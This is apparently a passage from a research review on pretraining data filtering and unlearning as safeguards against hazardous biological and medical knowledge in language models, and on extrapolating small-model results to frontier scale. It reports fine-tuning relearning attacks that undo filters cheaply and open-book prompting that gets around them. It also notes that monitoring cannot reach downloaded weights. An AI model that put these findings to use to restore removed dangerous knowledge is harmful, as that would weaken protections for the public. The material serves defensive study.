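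The gap also grows with size in protein models. Maiwald and colleagues trained models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. In one test, they correlated each model's ranking of mutation effects with laboratory results. From the smallest size to the largest, the correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered models but only 0.071, or 36% as much, for the filtered ones. On other proteins, the filtered models gained 99% as much as the unfiltered ones. At the two largest sizes, the gap in loss on viral proteins was still widening when training stopped, so longer training would probably have increased the effect. They trained only one model per setting, but Roland and colleagues found the same widening in text models up to 5 billion parameters.

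Experiments at a single model size can't show a trend, but they do show how filtering affects subjects harder than medicine. For *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained pairs of models from scratch on equal numbers of documents. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8% (each ±0.4 points). Chance is 25%, so filtering removed a third of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing. Scores on general knowledge, code and prose didn't fall significantly.

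That is a modest effect on a model that had little knowledge to begin with. It is in line with the Deep Ignorance results, where the extra-weak filter removed 28% of the twin's margin on the robust questions and the strong filter removed 42%. Chen and colleagues tried a range of filter thresholds and chose one to report, which may make the result look slightly better than it is. They describe the model only as "medium" in size, so nobody outside Anthropic can place it on a scaling curve. They left fine-tuning attacks to future work.

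One of their side results suggests that a filter's accuracy on labelled examples may not predict how well it works in training. The classifier that did best on their test documents was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a written definition of harmful content. It was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they used it as a second check on documents that a smaller classifier had flagged. With this check added, the trained model scored slightly higher on the dangerous questions than it did with no filtering. They suspect that the test documents, which a language model had written, were too unlike real web pages.

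### How much fine-tuning undoes the filter

Rathi and Radford fine-tuned every model on PubMed articles until its loss on other PubMed articles matched that of its unfiltered twin. They reported the compute this took as a share of pretraining compute. That share fell with model size for every method they tested, and it fell fastest for RMU, so RMU's disadvantage against filtering grew with size.

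Glarou and Jaggi repeated the experiment at four sizes and published the token counts. Their more aggressive document filter removed a fifth of the corpus, starting with the most medical documents, and caught 99% of medical documents in tests. The table shows relearning budgets in millions of PubMed tokens, averaged over three fine-tuning runs.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Document filtering with suppression |
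|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

About three fine-tuning steps of 40,960 tokens each were enough to undo document filtering at every size. At the Deep Ignorance training speed, this would take one H100 about a second for the largest model. The fall from 0.13 to 0.10 million tokens is less than one step, and each model comes from a single pretraining run, so it is safer to treat this column as flat than as a downward trend.

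The last column shows DETER, which filters the data and also trains the model to predict medical text badly. It adds one suppression step after every 50 ordinary training steps, using some of the removed medical documents, which increases pretraining compute by about 2%. Compared with filtering alone, DETER raised the relearning budget threefold at the smallest size and about twentyfold at the largest.

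The twentyfold figure needs some caution. The team used gentler suppression steps at the largest size than at the other three. They also continued the attack on the two largest models well past the point where PubMed loss had recovered, to 16 million tokens at the largest size. By then, the suppressed model did no worse on medical questions than the token-filtered one. Suppression slows relearning a great deal at first, but its advantage over a good token filter disappears within an attack that still takes very little compute.

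A separate test in the same paper shows that the starting loss is a poor predictor of relearning. Training software keeps running averages of recent gradients and uses them to set the size and direction of each step. When suppression and ordinary training shared these averages, a 113-million-parameter model's final loss on PubMed was 11 higher than the twin's. With separate averages, it was only 0.5 higher. Yet the relearning budgets were almost the same, at 1.62 and 1.66 times the budget for filtering alone, because nearly all of the extra loss vanished in the first few fine-tuning steps.

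Other groups measured far larger budgets. Shilov and colleagues trained 254-million-parameter models on Wikipedia with biology filtered out. The filtered models needed 85 million tokens of biology with the weak filter and 92 million with the strict one, while their RMU model needed 13 million.

The 6.9-billion-parameter Deep Ignorance models appear to be the largest with published relearning results. The longest attack by O'Brien and colleagues ran for 10,000 steps, or two passes through the WMDP-Bio forget papers, and still left the filtered models below their unfiltered twin. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that recovering the lost performance takes the 305 million tokens used in that attack, at a cost of about $50. Since the attack ended before the models had fully recovered, it must need more tokens than that.

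O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text. The filtered models' scores on the virology questions didn't change, while the circuit-broken twin's knowledge quickly came back, which suggests that only the twin still had it. But the filtered models answered virology questions well when the prompt included the abstract of the relevant paper.

### Why the two trends don't contradict each other

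At 20 tokens per parameter, Glarou and Jaggi's smallest model trained on 2.26 billion tokens and their largest on 20.6 billion. For document filtering, the relearning budget as a share of pretraining was:

- 113 million parameters: 0.13 million ÷ 2.26 billion ≈ 0.0058%
- 1,030 million parameters: 0.10 million ÷ 20.6 billion ≈ 0.0005%

The tokens an attacker needs, as a share of pretraining, fell by a factor of 12, mostly because the larger model had trained on nine times as much text. The number of tokens hardly changed. For the suppressed models, the number rose fivefold, but the share still fell from 0.017% to 0.010%.

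Undoing the filter took about seven times as many operations at the largest size as at the smallest, because a larger model uses more operations to process each token. Across the four experiments, then, as model size increased, the attack required more compute and about the same number of tokens, but it shrank as a share of pretraining.

Compute slowdown compares two pretraining runs, measuring how far the filtered model falls behind an unfiltered twin that learned medicine along with everything else. It grows with model size because larger twins learn more medicine. About 9% of the corpus is medical, so the twin sees roughly 0.2 billion medical tokens at the smallest size and 1.9 billion at the largest. The filtered model sees very few at either size.

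An attacker doesn't have to repeat that process, because fine-tuning starts with a model that has already learned English, some statistics and a good deal of biology, and trains it only on medical text. A larger filtered model has learned more of the related material, so it can learn more from each medical article.

The slowdown can also grow while the gap in loss stays the same. In Glarou and Jaggi's document-filtered models, the loss on correct answers to medical questions was 1.39 above the twin's at the smallest size and 1.27 above it at the largest. They don't report slowdowns, but a constant gap represents more compute as the twin's loss falls. On the invented curve in the previous section, a gap of 0.2 is a slowdown of 2.9 when the twin's loss is 3.0 and 3.6 when it is 2.5, although the attacker has the same gap to close in both cases.

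Whether larger models need more or fewer tokens to relearn depends on whether the gap left by filtering or the speed of learning grows faster with model size. Larger protein models improved faster with each fine-tuning step, but they had so much more to recover that they needed more tokens, contrary to what Maiwald and colleagues had expected. The two smallest models had caught up by the first checkpoint, at 131 million tokens. Converting the published compute figures into tokens gives roughly 0.3 to 0.4 billion for the model with 150 million parameters and about 1 billion for the one with 650 million.

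The trend is less clear after that. Recovery took 14 to 24 exaFLOPs (10¹⁸ operations) at 3 billion parameters, compared with 4.1 to 4.6 at 650 million. But the larger model uses 4.1 times as many operations per token, so it needed between 0.7 and 1.4 times as many tokens. The whole increase in compute could come from the extra operations per token.

Maiwald and colleagues say that their result is contrary to Rathi and Radford's, because the share of pretraining needed for recovery grew with size. Part of the disagreement comes from the denominator. They trained every model on the same 315 billion tokens, so the share can only move in step with the budget. If we divide the same budgets by 20 tokens per parameter, the share falls from over 10% at 150 million parameters to about 2% at 3 billion. (This is only arithmetic. Protein models that had actually trained on so little data would have had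 smaller gaps to close.)

The share of pretraining doesn't matter for judging an unlearned model. The unlearned model and the reference are the same size and were trained on the same number of tokens, so its denominator cancels when we compare them.

### Budgets from 0.1 million to a billion tokens

The absolute budgets are harder to reconcile. The table gives the figure for the largest filtered model in each experiment.

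| Experiment | Parameters | Fine-tuning text | Target | Forget-domain tokens per step | Relearning budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | PubMed articles | Twin's loss on PubMed | 41,000 | 0.10 million |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Wikipedia biology, mixed with other articles | Twin's loss on Wikipedia biology | 260,000 | 85–92 million |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Biology papers | Twin's score on WMDP-Bio | 33,000 | More than 305 million |
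| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Viral proteins | Twin's loss on viral proteins | 262,000 | 0.8–1.3 billion |

Model size can't explain these differences. Glarou and Jaggi's 224-million-parameter model is close in size to the Wikipedia model but needed only 0.12 million tokens, about 700 times fewer.

The target probably explains most of that gap. The filtered medical models apparently reached the twin's loss by learning the style of journal articles (see the previous section). They could do this because PubMed's style was also fairly new to the twin, which had trained on educational web pages. In the Wikipedia experiment, both models had already trained on billions of tokens of Wikipedia, so they had no new style to learn, and the filtered model could catch up only by learning biology.

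The two budgets differ greatly as a share of the text removed. The Wikipedia corpus contained about 137 million tokens of biology, and the weakly filtered model had to train on 62% of the amount the filter had removed. For the 224-million-parameter medical model, the budget was about 0.03% of the medical text in the twin's training data. That is too little to learn medicine from, so the smaller budget must measure something much easier than recovering the subject.

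Raising a filtered model's exam score is harder than lowering its loss. A few medical articles can teach a model that "patients" often "received" a "dose", which lowers its loss on every other medical article, but a question on WMDP-Bio may depend on a fact that appears in only one or two papers. The amount of fine-tuning needed for the same exam also depends on the text used. When Rosati and colleagues trained the Deep Ignorance models directly on WMDP-Bio questions, the filtered model got most of the way to its unfiltered twin's score on held-out questions in 293 updates. By comparison, 10,000 steps of training on papers were not enough.

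The compute needed to undo a filter also depends on how broad the filtered subject is, even within a single domain such as proteins. At 650 million parameters, the filtered protein model had caught up on most human-infecting viruses by the first checkpoint, after at most 0.6 exaFLOPs. It needed 4.1 to 4.6 exaFLOPs to catch up on a group of unclassified viruses and viruses that infect bacteria. A single family, the retroviruses, dominates the human-infecting group, so a model can probably learn much of it from a limited set of similar proteins. Reporting only that group would have made the filter look at least seven times easier to undo than the other group suggests.

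The attack settings also make a difference:

- **Learning rate.** Glarou and Jaggi searched for the rate that undid each model's filter fastest and ended up between 0.001 and 0.002. O'Brien and colleagues used 0.00002 throughout. Larger models usually need lower rates, but with only one setting it is impossible to know how much faster a tuned attack would have been. They also averaged the results of four attacks, two of which trained only small add-on weights, whereas a real attacker would keep the best one.
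- **Optimiser.** This is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. With AdamW, the standard choice, in both pretraining and fine-tuning, Glarou and Jaggi's smallest filtered model needed 0.27 million tokens. With a newer optimiser called Muon it needed 0.13 million.
- **Batch size.** A single fine-tuning step in the Wikipedia experiment used 260,000 tokens of biology, about twice the *entire* budget of any document-filtered model in the medical one. Large batches use up tokens quickly even if the model would have learned as much from fewer.

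The filters differ in how much they miss, and leftover material speeds up relearning. Rathi and Radford deliberately mislabelled some of the words in the training data for models of up to 521 million parameters. When the classifier was fairly accurate, even a small rise in its error rate made filtering much less effective, but further errors mattered less once it was poor. Starting the filter only after the first 40% of training made it about ten times less effective.

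These experiments differ in nearly all of these ways at once, so there is no way to tell how much each contributes. A filtered model's budget of 0.1 million tokens in one paper is not comparable with an unlearned model's budget in another. That comparison would make the RMU model in the Wikipedia experiment look 130 times more resistant than a model that never learned its forget domain.

### Comparing filtered and unlearned models

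Both models went through the same attack, so dividing the filtered model's budget by the unlearned model's removes some of this variation, but the ratios still vary widely.

| Experiment | Filtering | Unlearning | Filtered budget ÷ unlearned budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rathi and Radford, 1.8 billion | Documents | RMU on the unfiltered model | 1.5 |
| Same | Medical words, loss masking | Same | 3 |
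| Same | Medical words, removal | Same | 13 |
| Shilov and colleagues, 254 million | Biology articles | RMU on the unfiltered model | 6.5 |
| O'Brien and colleagues, 6.9 billion | Documents | Circuit breaking on the unfiltered model | More than 10 |
| Glarou and Jaggi, 1.03 billion | Documents | RMU on the *filtered* model | 0.7 |

For the last row, Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model that had already gone through document filtering, so the result doesn't show that RMU beats filtering. The extra 0.05 million tokens is about one fine-tuning step. The row also doesn't measure how well RMU removes knowledge that a model has learned.

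The first three rows use the same unlearned model, so the range from 1.5 to 13 comes from the choice of filter. The word-removal model is probably closer to real ignorance of medicine, but it has also learned to predict placeholders in place of medical words, which may slow its relearning a little.

The ratio of 6.5 is approximate. The published recovery points are 50, 325 and 350 steps, all multiples of 25, so the team probably measured the loss every 25 steps. If so, the RMU model could have recovered anywhere from step 26 to step 50, and the true ratio could be between about 6 and 13.

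The unlearning method's settings can change the ratio too. Rathi and Radford had RMU push the activations equally hard at every model size. Glarou and Jaggi point out that the typical size of the activations differs between models, so the same push is a different intervention in each. They scaled the push to each model and searched for the settings that made relearning slowest without doing too much damage elsewhere. Their RMU models then kept a small, steady advantage over filtering alone at all four sizes.

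That steadiness raises the possibility that some of the decline Rathi and Radford found in RMU's performance relative to filtering as models grow came from a push that suited the small models better than the large ones. It doesn't refute their finding, because the two teams started from different models. Repeating the experiment on unfiltered models with the push scaled to each size would show whether the push contributed to the decline, and the fine-tuning would take very little compute at these sizes.

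## Predicting a frontier-scale result from small runs

The largest filtered models with published relearning results used about five orders of magnitude less compute than a likely frontier run of late 2026. Judging a frontier model by them requires extrapolating across that gap. Developers already do something similar when they choose training data. They train small models on several candidate datasets, then use the dataset that gave the best results for the large run. Several groups have tested how reliable these small runs, called small-scale proxies, are.

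### How well small runs predict larger ones

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained models of several sizes on ten different datasets and measured their loss on six tests. Their largest model had 760 million parameters. For each test, they checked whether the datasets that gave a small model a low loss also gave the large model a low loss. Models with 57 million parameters, trained with 175 times less compute, generally agreed closely with the large one. At 40 million parameters and 370 times less compute, the agreement was still close on four of the tests but weaker on SQuAD and TriviaQA. (These are ratios of compute. In parameters, the two proxies were only 13 and 19 times smaller.)

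SQuAD tests reading comprehension on a given passage, and TriviaQA tests general knowledge. TriviaQA is probably the closest of the six to the exams that researchers give filtered models, because its answers depend on particular facts. Two tests are limited evidence, but a proxy's weakness on them is a particular concern for research on filtered models.

More encouragingly, proxies could predict the large model's losses even on tests where the proxies' own accuracy was no better than guessing. This supports measuring task loss in models too small to score above chance.

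Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, measured how often small models correctly predict which of two datasets will be better at 1 billion parameters. They trained 1,050 models, covering 25 datasets, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds. Models with 150 million parameters were right for about 80% of dataset pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The 1-billion-parameter models used only about 44 times as much compute as these smaller ones. None of the eight methods they tried for fitting a curve through several small sizes beat ranking the datasets at a single size with the same compute.

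The results varied a lot between tests. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, proxies with 100,000 times less compute were consistently useful. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions, the only proxies that did noticeably better than guessing were partly trained copies of the 1-billion-parameter models. Three other tests gave no useful signal until the proxies passed a certain amount of compute, and then became steadily more predictable. A team that builds a new virology test doesn't know in advance which of these tests its own will resemble.

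Using the probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy helped a good deal. With measures of this kind, proxies could predict the better dataset more than 80% of the time on several tests, including MMLU, with 0.01% of the compute. On five tests, the raw probability of the answers predicted better at small sizes than measures that penalise the model for favouring wrong answers. Knowing that a model has become more fluent may be enough for choosing general training data, but it isn't enough for a filtered reference, because a model can learn to imitate medical prose without learning medicine. A team should therefore still report the losses on wrong answers.

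Training settings can also reverse a result. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a 125-million-parameter model on a web dataset called DCLM and on a version with more of the duplicates removed. DCLM gave better results at one learning rate, but a slightly higher rate reversed the order. They then compared 23 datasets, tuning 1-billion-parameter models separately for each one because developers tune their settings to the dataset they have chosen. Small models trained at a standard learning rate often ranked the datasets very differently from the tuned models. When the small models used a learning rate at least 30 times lower, the correlation between the two rankings rose above 0.95, where 1 would mean an identical order.

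The proposed explanation is that with tiny steps, the result depends mainly on whether the training text moves the weights in a direction that also lowers the loss on the test text. With larger steps, it also depends on the curvature of the loss, which differs between datasets.

Such a low learning rate doesn't work well for filtered references. The model learns much less from the same number of tokens, so the twin might never pick up the subject, leaving no gap to measure. The warning about settings still applies, because the strength of RMU's push on the activations can also suit one model size better than another. Before reporting that one filter or unlearning method beats another, a team should repeat the smallest comparison with a few different settings and check that the order holds.

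In all three studies, the "large" model had at most 1 billion parameters. Training Grok 4 took roughly 800,000 times as much compute as training the largest DataDecide models.

### A narrow subject can disappear in the average

A proxy can predict a larger model's average loss accurately and still mispredict its loss on virology text. Suppose virology makes up 1% of the test text, and filtering raises the loss on it by 0.4. This raises the average loss by 0.004. If the average is 2.4, a proxy that predicts it to within 1% can be off by 0.024, which is six times the filter's effect on the average.

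Rankings don't show how large the differences are. An unlearning method ranks above one that leaves 90% of the knowledge in place whether it leaves 60% or 2%. The datasets in these studies also differed from each other far more than a corpus differs from the same corpus with 1% of its documents removed, which makes a high correlation easier to get. Khaddaj and colleagues, for example, compared single sources such as Wikipedia with collections chosen for particular tests.

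Knowledge of a rare subject can also appear suddenly as models grow. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, invented 320,000 people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, degree subject and employer. They mixed the biographies into ordinary web text and trained models with 14 million to 410 million parameters on 32 billion tokens. Models up to a certain size recalled almost nothing about these people, but slightly larger ones got more than 60% of the facts right. This threshold size was larger when the biographies made up a smaller share of the text.

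Longer training hardly helped. When biographies made up 20% of the text, a 70-million-parameter model still recalled almost none of them after seeing each one about 3,000 times. The same kind of jump appeared in the loss, so the jump isn't only an artefact of scoring answers as right or wrong.

Gu and colleagues explain this by comparing a model to someone packing a bag of limited size. The model lowers its average loss most by storing the patterns that reduce loss the most per unit of space. In a small model, common features of web text take up all the space. In a larger one, the remaining web patterns reduce loss less per unit of space than a rare fact does, and since all the biographies are equally common, nearly all of them become worth storing at about the same model size.

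This could lead a team to underestimate or overestimate the effect of filtering. If all its twins are below the threshold, filtering will seem to make no difference, and a line fitted to those results will predict no difference at any size. If the largest twin has just crossed the threshold, the line will be much too steep.

Models probably learn real subjects less abruptly. Some virology facts appear in thousands of documents and others in two or three, so a growing model should pass many thresholds one after another. Knowing general biology also helps a model learn virology, whereas no other knowledge helps it guess an invented person's birthday. Rathi and Radford's losses on medical text changed smoothly with model size. But Gu and colleagues conclude that a small model's results on a small subject may be little or no guide to a larger model's, which is a serious concern for research on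 narrow hazardous subjects.

### Extending a trend by six orders of magnitude

Suppose a team measures a compute slowdown of 10 in a filtered model trained with 10¹⁸ FLOPs, and a slowdown of 25 in one trained with 10²⁰. It assumes a power law, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic:

slowdown = constant × computeᵇ

The slowdown rose from 10 to 25 as compute rose by two orders of magnitude, so the exponent b, which is the slope of the line, is log₁₀(25 ÷ 10) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.20. To reach 10²⁶ FLOPs, a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4, the team must extend the line by six more orders of magnitude. The predicted slowdown there is 25 × 10^(6 × 0.20), or about 400.

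An error of e in the exponent multiplies this prediction by 10^(6e). An error of 0.05 changes it by a factor of 2, and an error of 0.2 by a factor of 16.

| True exponent | Slowdown at 10²⁶ FLOPs | Compute of an unfiltered model with the same loss on the subject |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 4 × 10²⁴ |
| 0.15 | 200 | 5 × 10²³ |
| 0.20 (the fitted value) | 400 | 2.5 × 10²³ |
| 0.25 | 790 | 1.3 × 10²³ |
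| 0.40 | 6,300 | 1.6 × 10²² |

Errors of this size are easy to make. On the invented loss curve used earlier to explain slowdowns, a 1% error in loss changes the slowdown by about 18%. If both of the team's measurements have independent 1% errors in loss, the standard error of the exponent is about 0.05. With 4% errors, the standard error would reach 0.2.

A wider range of sizes reduces the prediction error. The seven sizes that Roland and colleagues trained span four orders of magnitude of compute. Over that range, the same errors in the two end points would shift the exponent by about 0.025, and a prediction six orders of magnitude further out would be off by a factor of 1.4.

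The last column of the table matters more for a safety claim than the slowdown. With the fitted exponent, the slowdown is 400-fold, but the filtered model still predicts the removed subject as well as an unfiltered model trained with 2.5 × 10²³ FLOPs. That is about eleven times the compute of the unfiltered Deep Ignorance model, which had learned a fair amount of virology. At 10²⁰ FLOPs, the filtered model only matched an unfiltered one trained with 4 × 10¹⁸. As long as the exponent is below 1, filtered models get better at the removed subject as they grow, even while they fall further behind unfiltered models trained with the same compute.

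In Rathi and Radford's data, the loss of filtered models on medical text falls more slowly with compute than the loss of unfiltered ones, but it does fall. So filtering can become more effective with scale even while larger filtered models have more medical knowledge than smaller ones. A frontier reference model could therefore have much more knowledge of the subject filtered from its training data than any small reference model does.

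All of this assumes that the line stays straight. There are at least three reasons why it might not.

### Documents that the filter misses

Rathi and Radford raise the possibility of "U-shaped" scaling, in which filtering works better as models grow, up to some size, and then works worse. A sufficiently capable model might learn the subject from the few examples the filter misses.

A large filtered model can see more text on the filtered subject than a small unfiltered one. Suppose the subject makes up 1% of the corpus and the filter misses 2% of that text, which is about the miss rate O'Brien and colleagues found for their word list. A 1-billion-parameter unfiltered model trained on 20 billion tokens sees 200 million tokens on the subject. A 70-billion-parameter filtered model trained on 15 trillion tokens sees 3 billion missed tokens, 15 times as many. Many of these will be passing mentions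 or duplicates, so they are probably less informative per token. But the large model also learns more from each token, and the results of Gu and colleagues suggest that it may learn rare material that a small model does not.

The published trends so far don't show such a reversal. The gap kept growing with model size, up to 1.8 billion parameters in Rathi and Radford's experiments and up to 5 billion in those by Roland and colleagues. It grew in the former even though Rathi and Radford's best token classifier disagreed with its reference labels on 11% of tokens. But neither study used more than 100 billion tokens, so the text that filters missed was still fairly scarce.

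A developer could also set the filter to remove more text. Rathi and Radford tried a range of thresholds on models with up to 521 million parameters. At a given loss on other subjects, more aggressive filters reduced medical knowledge more, provided the models were large enough to learn those other subjects from the remaining text. They also raised the loss on everything else, which may be unacceptable in a product. A reference model doesn't have to be a good product, but if it has lost too much ordinary biology, developers can no longer use it to isolate the effect of removing virology.

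Labelling may get harder too. The language models that labelled Rathi and Radford's examples were far more capable than the models trained on the filtered text, but a frontier developer has no labeller far more capable than the model it is training. I doubt this matters much for recognising a virology paper, which doesn't take a frontier model. It could matter for text that improves a dangerous capability without being about the dangerous subject itself, a kind of text Rathi and Radford's classifier wasn't designed to find.

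One direct test would be to leave known amounts of the subject in the corpus and check whether they have more effect as the model grows. Training 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models with 0%, 2% and 10% of the subject left in would cost about $37,000 at 20 tokens per parameter. If the 2% made little difference to the smaller model but closed much of the gap in the larger one, that would be early evidence of a U-shape.

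### Working the subject out from neighbouring knowledge

Even a filter that removes all virology leaves chemistry, cell biology and genetics in the corpus. Humans worked out virology from observations and general science, so a sufficiently capable model might do the same. If so, the filtered reference model and its unfiltered twin should converge at some size, and the reference would no longer show how a model behaves without knowledge of virology.

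So far, the loss measurements suggest the opposite, that small models understate the effect of filtering. Roland and colleagues speculate that a small model lowers its loss on any subject mostly by learning ordinary language, which it can learn from other text. As models grow, they suggest, more of the unfiltered twin's improvement comes from learning the subject itself, which the filtered model can't learn from the rest of the corpus. This fits the packing explanation of Gu and colleagues, in which small models use their capacity for common patterns first.

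Filtered models still learn something about the missing subject. Maiwald and colleagues' filtered protein models were trained on no viral proteins, but their performance on viral proteins improved about a third as much as that of the unfiltered models. Some knowledge is also easier to reconstruct than the rest. A model may be able to derive a general principle of infection from cell biology, but it can't derive the result of a particular experiment.

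These tests also give a model no time to reason, because they measure only how well it predicts text or picks an answer. A model that can't recall a method might work it out over several pages of intermediate steps, and for a frontier model this route matters most. The Deep Ignorance models had no instruction training, and Rathi and Radford's largest chat model had only 1.8 billion parameters, so neither study could show much about this kind of reasoning.

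Rathi and Radford reply that filtering would still be useful, because a model that has to reason at length about a dangerous subject gives a monitoring system more to detect. That seems right for a model on the developer's own servers, provided the reasoning is written out where the monitor can read it. Monitoring doesn't help with downloaded weights, because an attacker can run them without a monitor. It also doesn't solve the problem with the reference, because if the reference can work out the subject, an unlearned model that matches it may be just as capable.

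Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a summary of work by Roland and colleagues, raises the possibility that some hazardous knowledge is too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly. If so, there may be no well-defined model, at any size, that lacks the hazardous knowledge and keeps the rest.

### Text supplied in the prompt

A model can also use knowledge that it never learned, if someone puts it in the prompt or the model finds it with a search tool. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question from each of 1,000 abstracts of papers in the WMDP-Bio forget set. An expert should be able to answer each question from memory, while a non-expert should find it hard without the abstract and trivial with it.

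In the "closed-book" version, the models saw only the question. In the "open-book" version, they also saw the abstract, and the filtered models did well, like the unfiltered one, so filtering had left their ability to read about virology largely intact. Circuit breaking stopped models from using the abstracts, but every defence, including filtering combined with circuit breaking, failed when the team fine-tuned the model first and then supplied the abstract.

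O'Brien and colleagues point out that in such cases the model may add little, since a person with the same search tool could find the paper directly. This reply is reasonable for simple questions but weaker for a frontier model that can read fifty papers, resolve contradictions between them and turn the result into a plan. The open-book test doesn't measure that kind of help, because it provides one short abstract that contains the answer.

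To account for retrieval in an unlearning comparison, researchers mostly need to state whether their claim covers models with tools. A filtered reference without tools can show whether knowledge is in another model's weights, but not whether that model would be unhelpful with a search engine. If the claim includes tools, researchers should give the same ones to the unlearned model, the reference and the twin. All three may perform alike, in which case the knowledge in the weights matters little for that task.

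*Deep Ignorance*'s lead author, Kyle O'Brien, doesn't expect filtering to be enough on its own. He writes in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that aggressive filtering may work for a while but "won't hold up as model capabilities improve". He wants models that can neither learn the filtered subject nor reason about it when it appears in the prompt, and he thinks this needs new science more than scaling up known methods.

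### Anthropic's experience with filtering

Extrapolation would matter less if a frontier developer published its own results. The closest thing is a short post on X by Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic. Wei wrote that the company had looked into filtering for chemical and biological weapons and decided against it.

Wei granted that jailbreaks and stolen weights matter much less if filtering keeps a model from learning a dangerous subject. But removing only text directly about these weapons had a relatively small effect on what the models could do, and broader filtering gave mixed results. Wei thought more research might have improved this, but probably only by removing so much biology and chemistry that the models would be much less useful to scientists. Wei also expected the problem to grow as models do more of their own research with tools. Anthropic preferred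 classifiers that screen a model's inputs and outputs, which it can update when somebody finds a new attack.

Kyle O'Brien welcomed the account in an online reply but wanted more evidence before changing his mind. He asked, among other things:

- How far did dangerous capabilities fall, compared with neighbouring harmless knowledge, relative to an unfiltered model?
- Was the filter a simple word list or a system with several stages?
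- Did Anthropic replace the removed documents with harmless ones on related subjects? In his own project, adding general biology in their place had prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge.
- Were the tests like textbook exams, or did experts design tasks that the model had to carry out over many steps?
- Did the company run these experiments, or did it extrapolate from simpler ones?

The last question matters most here. If Anthropic filtered a model near frontier size, Wei's account is direct evidence at a scale no public study has reached. If it used small models, the account depends on the same kind of extrapolation as everyone else's.

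Some readers thought Wei's account conflicted with the experiment by Chen and colleagues that Anthropic published in 2025. I don't think it necessarily does. The filter in that experiment removed a third of the model's margin over guessing, which is still a small change in what the model can do. Chen and colleagues also measured whether filtering reduced harmful knowledge, while Wei asked whether it gave enough assurance against misuse, including by models with tools. A filtered model can fail Wei's test and still be a good reference for unlearning.

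If Wei is right that narrow filtering had little effect on a large model, a narrowly filtered frontier reference might still have much of the knowledge the filter was meant to remove. The filter may have missed too much, the model may have inferred the missing parts, or the tests may have depended mainly on general ability. Answers to O'Brien's questions would help distinguish these explanations. Without them, I would be somewhat less confident in the small-model trend, but I would not conclude the opposite.

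O'Brien added that the research groups EleutherAI and Geodesic Research had wanted to study how filtering changes with scale, but lacked the compute. In 2026 he said he hoped they could start that year, perhaps in the second half. Roland and colleagues have since published results at seven sizes, with compute support from Anthropic and others, but their largest model is slightly smaller than the Deep Ignorance models. Stella Biderman told Fortune that developers with more compute avoid revealing details of pretraining because of competition and worries about copyright.

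### What a small reference supports

A small reference model is most useful for ranking methods. If one unlearning method leaves a model that relearns ten times faster than the reference, and another leaves one that relearns at the same speed, the second is probably better at larger sizes too. DataDecide gives reason for some caution, since one in five of its pairwise choices was wrong after only a 44-fold increase in compute, though many of those pairs must have been close. I would trust a tenfold difference that appears at several sizes, with each method tuned at each size, but not a 30% difference at one size.

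The direction of a trend has fair support within the range of model sizes that researchers have tested. As models grew, filtered models fell further behind their unfiltered twins on medical text, on viral proteins, and on a mix of cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code. It is reasonable to guess that the gap keeps growing beyond about 5 billion parameters, but leaks through the filter or the models' reasoning could plausibly stop that growth.

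The evidence that resistance to fine-tuning increases with scale is weaker. According to Anthropic's summary, bypassing the protection became relatively harder and more expensive as the models grew. But Roland and colleagues fine-tuned every model on the same half a million tokens per subject, which was about a fifth of the text on each subject in the twin's training data for the 50-million-parameter model and about 0.2% for the 5-billion-parameter model. That difference alone was likely to make the larger models look more resistant, and Roland and colleagues say they expected this pattern.

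An **absolute verdict on one large model** has the least support from small runs, which can more easily refute a claim of lost knowledge than confirm it. Suppose extrapolating from the small references gives a relearning budget of 40 million tokens at frontier size, with an uncertainty of a factor of 16 either way, so the true budget could be anywhere from 2.5 million to 640 million. If the developer's unlearned model recovers after 50,000 tokens, far below that range, the claim that it lost the knowledge is very probably false. If it recovers after 30 million, it could be performing like a model that never learned the subject, or relearning 20 times faster than such a model would. More fine-tuning of the large model cannot settle which, because the uncertainty is in the reference.

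### How to judge a claim about scale

1. **Compare the range tested with the distance extrapolated.** Convert the sizes to training FLOPs, then count the orders of magnitude from the smallest run to the largest and from the largest run to the target model. When the second number is bigger, read the claim as one about direction, whatever figure comes with it.
2. **Hold out the largest run.** Fit the trend to the smaller runs and predict the largest. If the prediction is off by 20% over one order of magnitude, an error that grows at the same rate reaches a factor of 3 over six.
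3. **Look for error bars at the largest size.** This is where researchers can least afford repeat runs and where one unusual run can tilt the whole line. The prediction should be a range that includes the uncertainty in the exponent.
4. **Match the subject.** A trend for medicine, at about 9% of the corpus, may not hold for a subject with a share of 0.5%. The filter's miss rate should be similar too.
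5. **Match the measure.** Average loss can't stand in for loss on the subject, and a test without tools can't support a claim about a model with tools. Even similar-looking measures can differ. Rathi and Radford compare a filtered model with smaller unfiltered models, while Roland and colleagues compare it with earlier stages of one unfiltered training run, so their figures aren't interchangeable.
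6. **Check the settings.** Each method should have its own tuning at each size, and the result should survive a modest change in learning rate.

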